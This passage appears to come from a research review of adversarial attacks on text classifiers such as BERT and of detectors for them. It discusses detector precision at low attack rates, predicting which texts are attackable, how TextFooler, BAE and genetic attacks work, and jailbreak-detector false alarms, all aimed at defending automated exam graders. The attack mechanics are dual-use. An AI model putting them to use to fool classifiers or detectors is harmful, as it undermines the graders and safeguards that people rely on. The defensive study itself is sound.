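The first row comes from Raina and Gales, who chose the best threshold for each dataset, and the other two from Zhu and colleagues, who fixed false alarms at 10%, so small differences between the rows mean little. There is no direct comparison. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tuck and Verma tested the residue detector, and Colombo and colleagues leave it out of their review of earlier work. On these figures the residue detector has performed well, but RTD-Guard gets similar scores under much easier conditions. It is unknown how well RTD-Guard would detect a memorised phrase at the end of an exam answer, because its tests used attacks tailored to each text.

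The idea behind residue has reappeared in work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a language model's safety training. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks cause small, structured changes in the model's internal activations.

### When few texts are attacked

All these scores come from tests in which attacks are common. Let π be the share of texts that are attacked, r a detector's recall, and f the share of honest texts that it wrongly flags. Then

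precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The residue detector has an F1 of 0.91 on IMDB. On a balanced test set, a detector that missed 9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of unattacked texts would get the same score. If only 1 text in 100 were attacked, about 9% of the texts it flagged would be attacked.

Catching more attacks hardly improves precision, and lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more. RTD-Guard caught 98% of PWWS attacks on IMDB at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which again gives a precision of 9%. For half its flags to be right, a detector that catches 91% of attacks must wrongly flag no more than 0.92% of unattacked texts. Yoo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both fixed the rate at 10%, more than ten times that limit, so their headline results are little guide to how the detectors would perform at the false-alarm rate an exam board needs.

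A detector's false-alarm rate can also rise once it is in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak detectors. One was a linear detector much like the residue detector, trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. With its threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection, it flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users when guarding Meta's language model Llama-2. An exam board that set its threshold on past candidates could have the same problem when it introduces the test in a new country. Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose to discredit a detector, as Rusert (2025) demonstrated in *RedHerring Attack*.

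Requiring two detectors to agree would cut false alarms sharply. Suppose each had the 9% error rates above, their mistakes were independent, and 100 of 10,000 texts were attacked. Both would flag 83 of the attacks and 80 honest texts, so about half the texts they agreed on would be attacks. Real detectors would do worse, because an oddly worded but honest answer may set off both. A single detector can still save work if a flag only sends an answer to a human examiner. With the same error rates, examiners would read 982 of the 10,000 answers, including 91 of the 100 attacks.

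## Which texts are easiest to attack

Before an attack happens, developers can ask which ordinary texts an attacker could exploit most easily. The answer is mainly useful for *adversarial training*, in which a developer attacks the training texts and trains the model on the altered versions with their correct labels. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced a synonym attack called TextFooler, reports that this makes a model harder to attack. But attacking every training text is slow, so it would help to know which ones are worth attacking. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023), Raina and Gales tried to predict which images are easiest to attack. They extended the method to text the same year in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*.

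### The smallest change that works

Raina and Gales measure a text's *attackability* by the smallest change that alters the model's output:

δ̂ = min G(x, x̃), where x̃ ∈ A and F(x̃) ≠ F(x)

Here x is the original text, x̃ is a rewritten version, and A is the set of rewrites the attack's rules allow, such as ones that only swap words for synonyms. Their earlier work counted edits, but G is a distance between embeddings. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the two texts into embeddings h and h̃ of length 1, and G = 1 − hᵀh̃, which is 0 when the embeddings are identical. For TextFooler, they also apply the same kind of distance to the swapped words.

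A text is *attackable* if δ̂ is below 0.15, *robust* if it is above 0.35, and neither if it is in between. Raina and Gales leave this gap because the usual limits on attacks let through unnatural rewrites. They therefore want a strict limit for calling a text attackable and a generous one for calling it robust. A text is *universally attackable* if it is attackable on every model considered. For example, a text with a δ̂ of 0.08 for one model, 0.12 for a second and 0.19 for a third would be attackable on the first two but not universally attackable.

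No attack tests every allowed rewrite, so in practice δ̂ is the smallest successful change the attack found. The true minimum may be smaller.

### Attacks agree about images

The image study used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Raina and Gales measured each image's attackability with a simple attack that changes all the pixels in a single step, then with five more elaborate ones. Images that were easy for the simple attack were usually easy for the others too. The rank correlations between the simple attack and each of the others ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that both attacks ranked the images in the same order.

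They then trained small networks to predict attackability from the internal representations of three image classifiers, and tested the predictions on a fourth. They compared the networks with a baseline that used the classifiers' confidence, on the theory that an uncertain prediction is easier to overturn. For universally attackable images, the networks hardly beat confidence, with F1 scores of 0.682 against 0.660 on CIFAR-10 and 0.831 against 0.827 on CIFAR-100. For universally robust images, the networks did far better than confidence, scoring 0.251 against 0.090 on CIFAR-10 and 0.565 against 0.074 on CIFAR-100. The robust images therefore provide most of the evidence for the paper's conclusion that uncertainty is an inadequate guide to an image's distance from the decision boundary.

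A model's confidence reflects only g, the margin by which it favours its current output. The distance to the decision boundary is roughly g/b, where b is the rate at which the most damaging small change reduces that margin. If b varies a lot between images, a confident prediction may still be easy to overturn.

In some models, the margin between the two highest class scores is enough to identify the inputs that are easiest to attack. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 adversarially trained image classifiers. In 30 of them, the margin closely tracked the distance to the decision boundary, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.85. In the other two, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.43, and a small network using the model's internal representation raised them to 0.57 and 0.62. Raina and Gales tested ordinary classifiers, so the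 two results are compatible. Whether confidence is a good guide to vulnerability seems to depend on the model's training.

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, estimate the distance from g, b and the curvature of the margin, and use it to predict how much effort an attacker will need to hide a pedestrian from an object detector. The estimates correlated with the actual effort across several attacks, which supports the earlier finding that attacks on images largely agree.

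Raina and Gales also tested their detector for its intended use, choosing which images to attack for adversarial training, by training a classifier on CIFAR-10 with only some of the images attacked. At every proportion tested, choosing images with the detector gave a more robust classifier than choosing at random or by uncertainty, and attacking 40% of the images was enough for competitive gains. They did not repeat this experiment with text.

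### Predicting attackable texts

For text, Raina and Gales used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and Twitter messages labelled with six emotions. They ran the TextFooler attack against three language models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, to find out which texts were attackable on each. For each model, they trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate, from a text's embedding, the probability that the text is attackable. Their detector averages the three probabilities. They had only 872 SST texts and 2,000 Twitter messages for training. They tested the detector on new texts and on a fourth model, ELECTRA, which they had not used in training.

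The table gives F1 scores for finding attackable texts, under four definitions of a correct answer. The confidence columns use the average confidence of the three known models. ELECTRA's own confidence gave almost the same scores.

| Text is attackable on | SST, confidence | SST, detector | Twitter, confidence | Twitter, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA ("all") | 0.243 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
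| All four models ("uni") | 0.110 | 0.281 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
| ELECTRA, but not all three known models ("spec") | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.222 | 0.236 |
| ELECTRA only ("vspec") | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.055 |

Confidence beats the detector on "spec" for SST and on "vspec" for Twitter, although Raina and Gales say the detector does best in every setting. Neither result is surprising, because the detector has no information about ELECTRA and can only find texts that are attackable on models in general.

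The detector is clearly better than the other methods at finding universally attackable texts, but its F1 scores are still low. If its precision and recall on SST were equal, about 72% of the texts it flagged would not be universally attackable. These texts are rare, which makes them harder to detect. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is now the share of texts that are universally attackable, and this sets a floor for the reported scores. ELECTRA's confidence scored only 0.103 on SST, so π is at most about 5%, or roughly 100 of the 1,820 test texts.

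The same formula suggests that on Twitter, confidence did no better than flagging every message. If so, 17.6% of messages would be attackable on all four models and 12.5% on ELECTRA but not all the others. Together these groups make up every message that is attackable on ELECTRA, and their total of 30.1% is close to the 29.6% implied by the "all" score. This is an inference, because the paper does not give the shares, but the detector was probably being compared with a baseline that did almost nothing.

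It is also unclear what the detector learned. Replacing one word changes the meaning of a five-word text more than a forty-word text, so longer texts may have a smaller δ̂ regardless of the classifier. An embedding may contain information about length that a confidence score lacks. Comparing the detector with a word count would have tested whether it relied on length, but Raina and Gales compared it only with confidence.

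### Attacks disagree about texts

The detector failed when Raina and Gales measured attackability with BAE instead of TextFooler. Both attacks first find the words that matter most to the prediction. TextFooler replaces them with words that have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, according to *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023). BAE hides a word and uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context, according to *Robust Text Classification* (2023).

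BAE generally needed smaller changes, so Raina and Gales lowered its threshold for attackable texts to 0.03. The detector and both confidence measures then all scored 0.555 for universally attackable texts on SST, and 0.582 or 0.583 on Twitter. Raina and Gales conclude that the detector does no better than confidence. The identical SST scores suggest that none of the three could do better than flagging every text. Flagging every text would score 0.555 if 38% of the SST texts were universally attackable. This is also an inference, but three methods that use different information would be unlikely to agree to three decimal places for any other reason.

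This happens because the two attacks rank texts in almost unrelated orders. Across the three known models, the rank correlation between TextFooler and BAE ranged from 0.059 to 0.165 on SST and from 0.026 to 0.087 on Twitter. A text that TextFooler can change easily is hardly more likely than any other to be easy for BAE.

Raina and Gales then added two more attacks, PWWS and an improved genetic algorithm. A genetic attack makes many altered copies of a text, keeps those that mislead the model most, then combines and alters them again. It needs only the model's outputs, so it suits black-box targets, according to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026). The table shows fooling rates on SST, with each attack using its standard limits.

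| Attack | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.7% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 76.1% |
| BAE | 63.9% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| PWWS | 78.2% | 70.8% | 74.9% | 73.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.6% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| At least one of the four | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |

As Raina and Gales say, the last row is further evidence that different attacks succeed on different texts, but a small group of texts also seems to resist every attack. If the attacks' successes were independent, only 0.3% of texts would survive all four attacks on BERT (0.193 × 0.361 × 0.218 × 0.194), but 3.9% did. On the other three models, too, survivors were several times more common than they would be if the successes were independent. The detector's results support this, since it kept some of its advantage in finding universally robust SST texts under BAE, with an F1 of 0.250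 against 0.129 for the known models' confidence.

Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement between attacks to the different rewrites each one allows. In "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful", TextFooler might replace "wonderful" with "marvellous", while BAE might use "convincing", which fits the sentence but is not a synonym. If the classifier misclassifies the review with "convincing" but not with "marvellous", the review is attackable by BAE but may be robust to TextFooler. Image attacks avoid this problem because they can all produce roughly the same altered images.

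The explanation is plausible, but Raina and Gales did not test it by giving two attacks the same list of allowed replacements. The attacks also differ in other ways. TextFooler's δ̂ accounts for distances between individual words, while BAE's uses only the distance between whole texts, and each attack may miss the true minimum by a different amount.

Some of the measured attackability may come from attacks that change a text's meaning, rather than from the model's errors. If BAE replaced "wonderful" with "dull", for example, the classifier should change its answer. In *Whispers of Doubt*, a human labeller judged 12% of TextFooler's altered news stories invalid, along with 35% of its examples in a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The threshold of 0.15 should exclude many bad rewrites, but probably not all.

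On this evidence, attackability depends on the model and the permitted rewrites as well as the text, so calling a text attackable means little without naming the attack. Robustness may depend more on the text itself, though the evidence for that comes from a few texts in one dataset.

### Other ways to predict vulnerability

Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, studied which texts are vulnerable by making small changes to the word embeddings of training texts and recording how much the model's error rose. Most of the vulnerable texts were ambiguous and hard even for people, while the most robust ones were easy to understand.

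The results from Zheng and colleagues also complicate the advice to concentrate on attackable examples. Training BERT on the most robust half of SST raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 6.1% to 23.9%, while training on the most vulnerable half lowered it to 4.7%. This is compatible with the image study, because Zheng and colleagues trained on unaltered texts and Raina and Gales on attacked images. But developers using ordinary training should not favour the vulnerable examples. Zheng and colleagues also prevented the model from becoming overconfident on the robust texts, which raised its accuracy to between 42% and 56% under each of three word or character attacks. Their way of sorting texts therefore helped against attacks not used in the sorting, although they did not predict which new texts each attack would change.

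Later work has made more progress in predicting attack success across whole datasets than on single texts. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, predict an attack's overall success rate from 13 features of the training data, such as the number of classes and of distinct words. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation for BERT and 97% for RoBERTa. A developer could use this method to learn that a model will be fragile, but not to identify which inputs are at risk.

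For large language models, researchers have mostly studied ordinary rewording rather than deliberate attacks. *ProSA* (2024) found that the more confident a model is on a question, the less its answer depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which wordings of a question a model would answer correctly. On trivia questions, the best predictor was right 66% of the time, while models asked to predict their own success were right only about half the time.

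In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from the question and how much from its wording. Wording accounted for about half of the variation in most open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The most harmful word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 percentage points across six benchmarks. So even without an attacker, the question alone is not enough to predict whether a model will answer correctly.

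None of these later studies predicts which individual texts are vulnerable across different attacks. This matters for exam boards because the 2023 text study covered only word substitution in classification, while a candidate who uses a memorised phrase adds words to an answer that a grader will score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training a scoring model to resist word swaps often does little to protect it against inserted content. To find out which answers are most vulnerable to an added phrase, a board would have to measure that directly.
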